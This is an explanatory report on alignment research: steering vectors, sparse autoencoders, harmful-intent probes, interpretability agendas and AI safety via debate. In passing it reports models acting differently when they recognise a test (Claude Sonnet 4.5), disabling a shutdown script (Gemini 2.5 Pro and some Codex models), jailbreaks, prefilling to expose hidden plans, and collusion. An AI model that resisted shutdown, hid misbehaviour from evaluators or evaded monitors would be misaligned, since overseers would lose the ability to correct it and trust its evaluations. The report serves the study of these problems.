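Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. Simple difference vectors and sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate way of finding directions in a model's activations, were well behind. The contrast with the earlier toxicity result is probably due largely to the models. Gemma 2's developers had trained the tested versions to follow instructions, and the better a model does this, the less anyone gains by changing its activations.

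The ranking may depend on how carefully researchers choose the directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the sparse autoencoder's features with supervision and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. They call this a partial rebuttal. But the extra supervision makes steering more work to try, and being easy to try was its main advantage over fine-tuning.

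*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench checks only whether steering harms fluency and instruction-following. A steered model might pass both checks and still be worse at mathematics. Studies it cites found that steering can make text less coherent, that it can involve a trade-off between the desired behaviour and the model's abilities, and that its effect varies from one input to the next. Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of behaviour, and one tests steering in 32 languages.

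The adoption rule helps explain why steering remained popular with researchers despite these results. A product developer who wants more formal answers can ask for them in a prompt and see the result in seconds, so even an afternoon spent on a vector is wasted if a prompt does the same job. Researchers often want something a prompt can't do. They can gradually increase a vector's strength to see how a model changes as one internal quantity grows, and they can use a persona vector to detect a shift in the activations before any text appears. AxBench included a test of this second kind, detecting whether a concept was present in a text, and the simple difference between average activations was among the best methods.

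## Interpretability: a team drops the ambition and keeps the tools

Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders both pick out directions in a model's activations. People use a steering vector to change or detect one property they have already chosen, whereas researchers developed sparse autoencoders as part of an agenda to understand everything a network does.

Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's weights and activations to explain its behaviour. In its ambitious form, it aims to reverse-engineer the whole network, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. The main assumption is that the network's computation divides into parts people can understand, and that researchers can find nearly all of them.

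Completeness matters for the claims alignment researchers want to support. One clear example is enough to show that a model represents deception, but to show that a model isn't planning to deceive anyone, researchers have to rule out such a plan everywhere. They can't do that with a method that leaves a tenth of the model's activity unexplained.

In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up this goal but kept most of its methods. Researchers elsewhere, including some at OpenAI, continued to pursue the goal.

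### How a sparse autoencoder works

A typical neuron in a neural network responds to many unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it gives them overlapping directions. This works because the network needs only a few concepts at a time. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of a free set of sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a model that uses the concept of relativity to answer a question about Einstein, but probably not to write about omelettes.

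A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical report on the same set, define it in two steps. An encoder turns a list of $n$ activations, $x$, into a much longer list of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

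Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the activations, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ is the strength of that direction in the current text. These directions are the features. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, where $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is the amount each one adds to the loss. Suppose $\lambda = 0.001$ and the autoencoder can rebuild some activations with an error of 0.20 using 50 features, or 0.17 using 100. The totals are 0.25 and 0.27, so training favours the 50-feature description, although it is less accurate.

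The number of active features changes in jumps, so it is hard to reduce with a training method that follows slopes. Early versions penalised the total strength of the features instead, and had trouble detecting which features were present and estimating their strength. Lieberum and colleagues used the JumpReLU function, which keeps a number if it is above a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise, and they approximated the missing slope.

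The autoencoder learns features that nobody specified in advance, and researchers then work out what each one means by reading the passages that activate it most. One feature in Gemma Scope responds to idioms, such as "socks" in "knock their socks off" and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". The main advantage over a steering vector is that an autoencoder can find properties nobody has thought of, while a steering vector needs a pair of prompts chosen for a known property. If the method worked perfectly, it would turn any activation into a short, readable list of concepts.

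### What Gemma Scope cost

Gemma Scope covers every layer of the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2, and a few layers of a larger version. It contains more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, though many of the features probably overlap.

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3, over eleven times what Ouyang and colleagues used for the largest InstructGPT. They also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, equal to roughly a million copies of the English Wikipedia. Activations from one position in one layer of the 9-billion-weight model took up about 100 tebibytes, because they recorded several thousand numbers for each of 8 billion words or word fragments. Storing the activations still took fewer resources than running the model again for each new autoencoder.

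This makes $c$ very large in the adoption rule $p \times b > c$, and few groups outside a large company could have afforded it. Lieberum and colleagues contrast sparse autoencoders with steering vectors and probes on this point. Because Google released the set, others don't have to pay that cost again, and a student can look up a feature on the website Neuronpedia without training anything.

The release did not make it easier to judge the quality of the autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on how to measure it reliably. Their main measure was how much worse the language model predicted text when they replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. They also counted the active features and measured the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how small the errors had to be for the features to be useful.

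### The harmful-intent test

In March 2025 the same team published a test that did not depend on those measures. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with ambitious tasks, they should already help with a simpler one that people cared about. The task they chose was detecting when users asked a chatbot for something harmful, including when they disguised the request with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's safety training.

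The alternative was a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the activations $h$ directly. It learns one weight for each number in the list and outputs

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the function that RLHF uses to turn scores into probabilities. Training one requires labelled examples and very little computing.

Smith and colleagues expected the autoencoder's features to do better in unfamiliar situations. A probe that can use every number in the activations might rely on coincidences in the training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should have to rely on what makes a request harmful.

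The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The test set also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming passage in capital letters. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

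The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

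Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$ instead of the originals, to see whether the autoencoder was discarding something that mattered:

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations (AUROC) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop when the probe sees Gemma Scope's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
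| Drop after fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If the drops are also measured in AUROC, the original probe ranks about one in a thousand pairs of unfamiliar prompts in the wrong order, and the probe on Gemma Scope's reconstruction about one in twenty. A reconstruction error that hardly matters on familiar text can therefore mean losing something important on unfamiliar text. This is a problem for the ambitious agenda, which depends on knowing what its explanations leave out.

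Sparse autoencoders did prove useful in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the researchers noticed because one of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks. Cleaning up the data also helped the linear probe they were comparing against, so the comparison is slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, though other researchers had found similar flaws by simpler methods.

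The result has at least two explanations. The autoencoders may learn concepts badly, which better training might fix. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have lost to the linear probe. Smith and colleagues could not tell which was right, and said in hindsight they were unsure whether an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe.

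They would not have changed direction because of this experiment alone, but other results pointed the same way. Sparse autoencoders had performed disappointingly at making models forget dangerous knowledge and, in AxBench, at steering. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested them on a wide range of classification datasets and matched their apparent successes with simple alternatives. Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-wrote that paper, so it is not fully independent evidence. An Anthropic group led by Trenton Bricken did find that the autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology.

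The team decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders because it no longer expected them to transform the rest of interpretability, the hope that had best justified the field's large investment in them. It said they still had some use, and that it would return to them if someone made progress on their main faults.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team generalised the lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity in sparse autoencoders, but felt that it had learned little about whether they could do what it wanted. It learned far more from a few tests on concrete tasks.

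The post recommends that researchers name a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well if achieved, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. They should choose a proxy task that is measurable on today's models and tracks progress towards the goal. They should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and invent something new only when those fail. Anyone exploring out of curiosity should set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that can confirm the findings.

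The main example comes from Anthropic's usual alignment tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's interpretability team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although the DeepMind team says it would have expected them to help with such an abstract concept.

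Another example needed no access to the model's internals. In an experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of mathematics problems, and a message warned that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. This explanation may not hold for every model, since Palisade researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

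The team gives several reasons for changing course in 2025. Models had begun to show behaviour that worries alignment researchers, such as recognising tests, so there was more to study directly. Progress on full reverse-engineering had been disappointing. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, and the remaining error showed no sign of going away. Also, when a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes it hard to establish what each part does.

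The team mostly keeps its expertise. Its members know how to work with activations, investigate one strange behaviour in depth, and test competing explanations without a known correct answer. They think a careful change to a prompt requires much the same reasoning as a careful change to a network's activations. They also keep probes for monitoring misuse with little compute, steering vectors for cases where better training data is hard to make, and sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for. One of their student projects used autoencoder features to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and that changing this representation could make a model invent facts or refuse easy questions.

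Later the same month, Google released a much larger set of autoencoders, covering every layer of ten Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says both that the team has deprioritised fundamental research on such tools and that it hopes the community will find them useful. Producing the release involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025).

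The failed experiments improved the new set. Smith and colleagues had recommended fine-tuning existing autoencoders on chat data, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) did this for every chat model in the release. Smith's group had also noticed that the sparsity penalty only limits how many features are active on average. Two features that each respond to 10% of words receive the same total penalty as one that responds to 19% and one that responds to 1%, even though features that respond to very many words often have no clear meaning. The group experimented with penalizing the square of each feature's frequency. The squares add up to 0.02 for the even pair and about 0.036 for the uneven pair, so the uneven pair is penalized more. The new release includes a penalty aimed at the same problem.

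### Judging tools by the decisions they enable

The pragmatic argument implies a standard for interpretability, which is that a tool is worth as much as the decisions it improves.

Suppose developers see a model disable a shutdown script. They think there is a 95% chance that it was confused and a 5% chance that it wants to keep running. Retraining would mean a loss of 10, and ignoring a real problem would mean a loss of 100. Without further evidence, they should leave the model alone, at an expected loss of 5. With a reliable test, they would retrain only when there is a real problem, at an expected loss of 0.5, so the test is worth up to 4.5. Even an excellent account of how the model does arithmetic would be worth nothing here, because the developers would act the same way with or without it.

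By this standard Lindsey's vector did very well, because it showed that a score of 0% was no reason to trust the model. The standard also explains why sparse autoencoders did worse than probes in the harmful-intent test. A company that wants to block harmful requests needs to identify them, and the probe does that.

The standard is harder to apply to decisions that nobody faces yet. DeepMind's proxy tasks are meant to stand in for them, but the team admits that proxies can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score well on a poorly designed benchmark but miss a model that lies strategically without writing that down. One commenter raised the example of prefilling. A researcher writes the opening words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works well on current models, but smarter ones may learn to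 watch for it. He wanted more experiments on models that researchers had deliberately made suspicious of prefilling.

Richard Ngo objected to the whole style of reasoning. He doubted that anyone could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's discoveries would change the world, and thought that researchers who only pursue plans with a foreseeable payoff would miss such discoveries. Rohin Shah, who had advised the DeepMind team, answered that the great majority of progress comes from incremental approaches, and that several of them could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. Ngo clarified that he thought only principled work could be relied on to do good, not that everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He counted agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability as almost the only examples of principled work. They disagree about whether incremental work helps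 on average, which no experiment on sparse autoencoders could resolve.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had also worked on sparse autoencoders, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He presented it as his personal view and gave two reasons for trying to understand networks fully.

One was that it makes hard cases easier to diagnose. A programmer can look for a bug by making the program print messages as it runs, but each message is only one small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger shows the program's whole state, so the programmer often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this matters most when rival explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a scheming model is trying to look harmless.

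His other reason was that future AI may be very different from today's, and researchers who know why an alignment method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. Without that understanding, they are like someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works and has no idea when it will break again.

He also disputed the claim that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace the feature with what the explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the model gets. They can also check whether a proposed circuit, a set of connected parts that performs one task, is necessary and sufficient for that task. On the strictest versions of these tests, every existing method scores zero. Gao sees this as plenty of room to measure progress, and says the field should reward researchers for passing stricter tests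 even when the circuits look no more impressive.

His evidence was a study that changed the network to make it easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept across many neurons.

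They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as predicting whether a string of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do it with every other part frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

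The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer finds the earlier mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A second circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. From this the researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. In a simplified version, one open bracket in five words gives an average of 0.2, and so do two open brackets in ten words. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability that the researchers had not analyzed.

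The prediction is the best evidence for the ambitious side, because an explanation of one model revealed an unexpected weakness in others. DeepMind's team would also count it as a success, since they accept a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task.

The method is still limited. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while the GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 had 774 million weights. Sparse models are so inefficient that Gao and colleagues doubt they will ever match the best ordinary ones. They had only preliminary results for a technique that links a sparse model to an existing model to help explain the existing one.

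One commenter asked Gao what "full understanding" meant. If it meant that a person could answer any question about a model, it was impossible, because a capable model contains more detail about the world than a person can hold. More time per question would not help much, since the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturned the answer. If Gao only wanted answers better supported than today's, the commenter saw no reason to call the work ambitious. This is a good objection to the stated goal, but Gao's circuits suggest that the weaker version is still a different kind of research, because a gap in the explanation counts as a failure even when the explanation is already useful.

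### Training an assistant to do the interpreting

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a third reply from the same month, proposes handing the work to another AI system. It criticizes the pragmatic approach for neglecting how networks build complicated computations out of simple ones, and the ambitious approach for being indirect and possibly hopeless.

The alternative is for developers to train an AI assistant on a large amount of data for a task it could do well only by learning how another model works, such as predicting the effect of disabling certain neurons. They then give people a way to access what the assistant has learned.

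The worked example is a Predictive Concept Decoder, in which an encoder reduces a model's activations to a short list of concepts. A decoder receives only this list and uses it to predict what the model will do or to answer a user's questions about the model. Since all the decoder's information about the activations comes from the list, people can inspect the list to see what an answer is based on. Sparse features are valuable here because people can read them, whether or not they match the model's own concepts.

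This design scales with data and computing, unlike a method that takes a researcher-day per circuit. But it moves the understanding from people to the assistant. Under the proposal, a large enough assistant would presumably understand the model completely, while people would see only the list of what the encoder passes to the decoder. To rule out a hidden plan, they would have to trust that the encoder had not left it off the list.

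### When a better score comes without an explanation

A tool can improve a score without explaining anything. For example, the probe for harmful intent is nearly perfect, but its weights don't show what the model takes harm to be. If funders and team leaders keep only the methods that beat the alternatives on a task, they may get useful tools, but they aren't selecting for methods that explain models. This puts research that uses a model's internals at a disadvantage, because it takes more resources than prompting and the understanding it produces counts only if the score goes up.

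Tools that describe activations in ordinary language raise a similar worry. One language model takes another's activations as input and writes a sentence about what they represent. The description can sound right and help with a task even when part of it is made up, and readers cannot tell which part of the activations produced which words.

According to Google DeepMind, several steering vectors in Lindsey's project stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was in a test but did not bring out the bad behaviour. A team judged only on how rarely the model mentioned tests could have chosen one of those vectors and declared the model safe. A team rewarded for bringing out bad behaviour could have made the opposite mistake, because a vector could cause misbehaviour by carrying a misaligned concept of its own. The DeepMind team acknowledges this possibility but doubts it happened here. Lindsey's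 group uses objective tasks mainly to check its conclusions at the end and avoids optimising for them along the way.

The objection is weaker against tasks that test an explanation directly. In one auditing exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other teams had to discover it. In another study, researchers claimed that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. If so, removing that direction should stop the model from refusing. Both tasks require some understanding of the model, though the DeepMind team notes that some solutions to the auditing exercise amounted to a clever search through the training documents. Gao also relies on metrics, but he and the DeepMind team disagree about whether to measure how much of a model an explanation covers or how much it helps with something else.

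### Results from 2026

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, is the clearest addition to the ambitious side. It tests whether researchers can explain single weights, not just the parts of a selected circuit. In sparse models, including one from Gao's study, a substantial share of the non-zero weights had explanations that passed two kinds of check, but far fewer did in an ordinary model with 70 million weights.

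Most weights in a sparse model are zero and need no explaining, so the paper's headline claim that most weights have an explanation is less impressive than it sounds. The result for the non-zero weights is more informative. It partly addresses a weakness Gao had admitted, that randomly chosen neurons and connections were much harder to interpret than those in his circuits. It also widens the gap between the networks researchers build to be understood and the ones people use. Even very small ordinary networks can be hard to explain. AlgZoo, a collection posted in January 2026, contains uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

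Anthropic's work partly supports both sides. In a project Lindsey supervised, Christina Lu spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. Her team found that the main direction along which the model's characters differed seemed to correspond to how much each resembled the Assistant. After that, the team settled on measurable tasks, such as testing whether holding the model to that direction made it resist jailbreaks. The DeepMind team thinks the project might have made no progress if it had started with the tasks. The finding is a direction in the activations, the kind of tool that takes the fewest resources, and by early 2026 Neuronpedia (2026) was hosting an interactive demonstration of it.

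Anthropic also traces circuits in its largest models. Gao counts this research as ambitious and thinks it gives up some rigour to work at that scale.

People still use the released autoencoders. Neuronpedia has pages for more than 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) introduces the set as background to a study of how further training changes a model. McDougall and colleagues said they made a second release partly because the first had led to good research by others.

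### Did the tools outlast the agenda?

The DeepMind team fits the general pattern in one respect. It stopped believing that researchers could explain nearly everything in a network but kept using probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. Under this report's definition, that counts as use by people who do not share the core bet.

But two of those three tools did not come from the ambitious agenda. Researchers were using probes before sparse autoencoders existed, and steering of the kind Lindsey used has roots in shard theory and in earlier work on image generators. Sparse autoencoders, the agenda's main tool, fared worst. They are still used for discovery, where they have few rivals, but were dropped for tasks that an easier method could do. So the team's change of direction supports the claim about ease of adoption more clearly than the claim that an agenda's outputs outlive it.

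The agenda is also still active. In Lakatos's terms, Gao's group has kept the hard core and replaced part of the protective belt, by making the weights sparse instead of searching for sparse features in an ordinary network. The group also correctly predicted a surprising new fact, as Lakatos required of a progressive programme. The DeepMind team changed the core, so it is now pursuing a different agenda with many of the same people and methods. For now, the agenda is dividing in two. This would become a case of tools outlasting an agenda only if the ambitious half faded and people still used its tools.

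Sparse autoencoders may be less durable than steering vectors. Researchers can usually recompute a steering vector for a new model in a few minutes. An autoencoder works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so when Google replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3, the team had to train a new set. People who don't believe in the ambitious agenda can easily use autoencoder features, as long as someone keeps paying to train new autoencoders.

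## Other explanations, and a test on a fixed list of agendas

Sparse autoencoders last only as long as someone pays to train new ones, however easy the existing ones are to use. So portability is not the only thing that decides what survives, and it may not be the main thing. At least five other explanations could account for the same pattern:

- People forget the tools that failed.
- People call a tool portable only after it has spread.
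- Companies adopt whatever improves their products.
- Full solutions have not had enough time.
- Methods outlast theories in every science, so alignment is nothing special.

### Tools that nobody remembers

Suppose alignment researchers have published 200 portable tools and 20 ambitious agendas, and one in twenty of each lasts. Ten tools and one agenda survive. Someone looking back sees ten times as many lasting tools and may conclude that tools last better, although the rates are identical. RLHF, steering vectors and weak-to-strong generalization are well known because they spread, so we can't estimate the rate from more examples like them without also including tools that fell out of use.

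Safety Gym lapsed, at least in its original form. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released it at OpenAI in 2019 to study safe exploration, the problem of getting an agent to learn by trial and error without causing accidents along the way. A simulated robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. At every step the program returned a reward for progress and a separate cost for damage, so researchers could state the problem as

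$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the total reward and cost that the agent's policy $\pi$ can expect, and $d$ is the most damage allowed.

OpenAI's Safety Gym is no longer maintained, though almost anyone would have called it portable in 2019. The code was free, came with baselines, and used Gym, the interface that reinforcement learning researchers already knew. But OpenAI later marked the code as an archive that it would not update, and the code relied on an old link to a physics simulator that also lost support. The program lapsed, but the design survived because a group at Peking University rebuilt the environments on maintained software and released them as Safety-Gymnasium in 2023.

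Causal scrubbing seems to have faded more completely. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published it in December 2022 as a way to test explanations of what a network is doing. The user writes down which parts of the network matter for a task, and which differences between inputs each part ignores. The program then replaces each part's activations with activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the swaps should do no harm. One way to score it is

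$$\frac{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{model}}},$$

where each $L$ is a prediction error. If the intact model has an error of 2, a model with randomly swapped activations has 4, and the scrubbed model has 2.5, the explanation recovers 75% of the performance.

People could use this whatever they thought of Redwood's plans, and it gave them a number to improve. But they needed a detailed explanation before running the first test, and finding one is most of the work in interpretability. An explanation in which every detail of the input matters could also get a perfect score, because it leaves the program nothing to swap.

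Redwood moved on to AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to subvert its users. Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, lists Redwood under AI control. It also lists 33 papers and posts on reverse-engineering networks, none with "causal scrubbing" in the title. Titles are a poor guide to the methods a paper uses, so this is only moderate evidence that causal scrubbing has fallen out of use.

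Safety Gym and causal scrubbing both had the features that are supposed to help an output last. But Safety Gym lacked upkeep, and causal scrubbing took a lot of work before it produced anything useful. Portability is therefore not enough to make a tool last, and a fair estimate of how much it helps would have to include many more tools like these, most of which left less of a record.

### Judging portability with hindsight

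Judging an output by features visible at publication keeps "portable" from simply meaning "widely used". But the person judging usually knows what happened to the output later, and this affects which features seem important.

In 2023, a supporter of steering vectors could have said that they were easy to try, and a sceptic could have replied that they did not work on the main commercial models, whose activations were inaccessible. Both would have been right. Someone who knows that steering spread will emphasise how easy it was to try, but if it had failed, the same person would probably emphasise the missing access. Hindsight has the opposite effect on Safety Gym, whose dependence on one simulator looks like an obvious weakness now but probably bothered few people in 2019.

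The claim is not completely circular, because "portable" does not just mean "successful". Safety Gym was portable but did not last, and "situational awareness" spread without a tool, a task or a metric. Hindsight could still affect judgments of portability in doubtful cases, and most cases are at least a little doubtful. The remedy is to have people rate outputs from the original papers without knowing what became of them. This is harder for famous outputs, because nearly everyone qualified to rate them already knows.

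### What companies can sell

Commercial demand is the strongest rival explanation for the largest successes. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. This work grew out of RLHF, and most of the industry pays for it. Three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI.

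The same survey estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies. To spread through a whole company, a method therefore has to appeal mostly to people whose job is to improve the product. Some researchers plan around this. AE Studio, a consultancy that funds its own alignment research, looks for methods with "negative alignment taxes", meaning they make a model more capable as well as safer.

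Demand explains less about the smaller successes. A team at Google adapted reflective oracles, though nobody sells them. Prompting usually beats steering in products, but Arb Research still lists 15 papers and posts from a single year on activation engineering, which includes steering vectors. Both spread among researchers, who wanted them for other reasons.

Demand also influences which methods last partly through portability, because a product team can only adopt what it can take out of the research and put into its own training system. Companies had a reason to want better judgements of long or difficult answers, which amplification promised, but they took the simpler part that already worked. Separating the effects of demand and portability would require comparing valuable methods that are easy to detach with equally valuable methods that are not. Examples of the second kind are hard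 to find, because companies rarely announce that they tried a method and couldn't make it fit. RLHF can't settle the question, since it was both portable and profitable, and people still dispute how much it contributed to commercial AI.

### Debate, and the time that full solutions need

An ambitious agenda may take longer to produce results than a tool. For example, researchers are still working on AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed at OpenAI in 2018.

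Two copies of a model give different answers to a question and take turns arguing in front of a human judge. Training rewards the copy that wins. The method assumes that honesty has an advantage, because a lie is harder to defend than to expose when both sides are equally able.

If the bet holds, a judge can settle questions that are far too large to check directly. Suppose each claim in an argument rests on two supporting claims, and this continues for 20 steps. The argument ends in $2^{20}$ claims, about a million, which is more than anyone could read. In a debate, the opponent chooses which supporting claim to attack at each step, so the judge follows a single path and checks only the claim at the end. If the conclusion is false, at least one supporting claim must be false at each step along the path, and a perfect opponent always picks a false one. The liar therefore ends up defending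 a claim the judge can see is false.

Irving and colleagues also put this in terms of complexity theory. A judge with limited time and one adviser can check answers to problems in a class called NP. With two advisers who debate perfectly, the judge can check answers to problems in PSPACE, a class that mathematicians believe is much larger. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, arguing for different digits, took turns revealing them.

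In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, then at OpenAI, described obfuscated arguments, a serious problem with the bet. A dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't point to the mistake, and a judge who checks one step at random finds it 1% of the time.

Tests with people and language models gave mixed results:

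- In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one round of opposing arguments did not help people answer hard questions about a text.
- In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker models acting as judges rose from 48% to 76%.
- The same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate reliably beat a single adviser assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. It beat simply asking the judge when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but otherwise the results were mixed.

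In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving published prover-estimator debate, an answer to the obfuscation problem. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability without having to find the mistake. If the estimator gives each of 100 steps a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them hold is $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$ if the steps are independent, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The prover can win only by showing that particular estimates are wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the mistake is.

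The burden falls on honest provers, because an honest argument with 100 sound steps could get the same estimates. They have to find arguments whose conclusions still hold after small changes in the probabilities, and nobody knows how many important truths have such arguments.

Debate research has also moved into new settings. Arb Research lists six papers and posts on debate from 2025, including one on whether debates help people assess controversial claims and one that sketches a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) based on debate. The 2026 work by Duclaux and colleagues on collusion is also relevant to debate.

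Work on debate continued after all three of its founders left OpenAI. Irving went to DeepMind and then to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and both organisations now work on it. This is a counterexample to the idea that ambitious agendas fade quickly. It is a weaker counterexample to the idea that nobody adopts them, because after eight years debate is still a research subject and not an established way to train models. Part of it has already been used apart from the larger agenda. In 2025 Hao Lang and colleagues used debate to improve the labels that a weak model gives a strong one, which requires no opinion about superhuman AI.

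RLHF took five years to get from the 2017 paper to InstructGPT, so it is reasonable to allow more than eight years for a full solution. When a medical trial ends and a patient is still alive, statisticians normally record only that the patient survived for at least the length of the trial. An agenda that people are still pursuing should likewise count as an unfinished observation, not a failure.

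The tools, like the agendas, are too new to show whether they last. Activation addition dates from 2023, so its survival to 2026 is little evidence that it will last to 2036. This short record equally weakens the claim that tools last and the claim that agendas don't.

Old ideas can also come back. "Mild optimisation", the family of ideas that includes quantilizers, means getting an AI to settle for good enough instead of the maximum. The annual survey's 2023 guess was that two people worked on it. Arb Research puts the figure at 10 to 50 in 2025, though part of the growth may come from counting different projects under the same name.

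### Methods papers in other sciences

In April 2025 the journal *Nature* combined five databases to rank the most-cited papers of the twenty-first century. Microsoft's paper on residual networks came first. It showed how to train very deep networks by having each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, which is also what lets a steering vector added at one layer carry through to later layers. The second paper described a way to analyse measurements of gene activity, and the third was a guide to finding themes in interviews and other text. The discovery of the Higgs boson ranked far lower. A 1951 paper by Oliver Lowry and colleagues on measuring the amount of protein in a solution still topped *Nature*'s all-time list, though Lowry once said he knew it was not a great paper.

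Scientists in every field use methods constantly and cite them each time, while few of them need any particular theory in a given week. Alignment tools probably get more attention than alignment agendas for the same reason, rather than because of something odd about alignment researchers.

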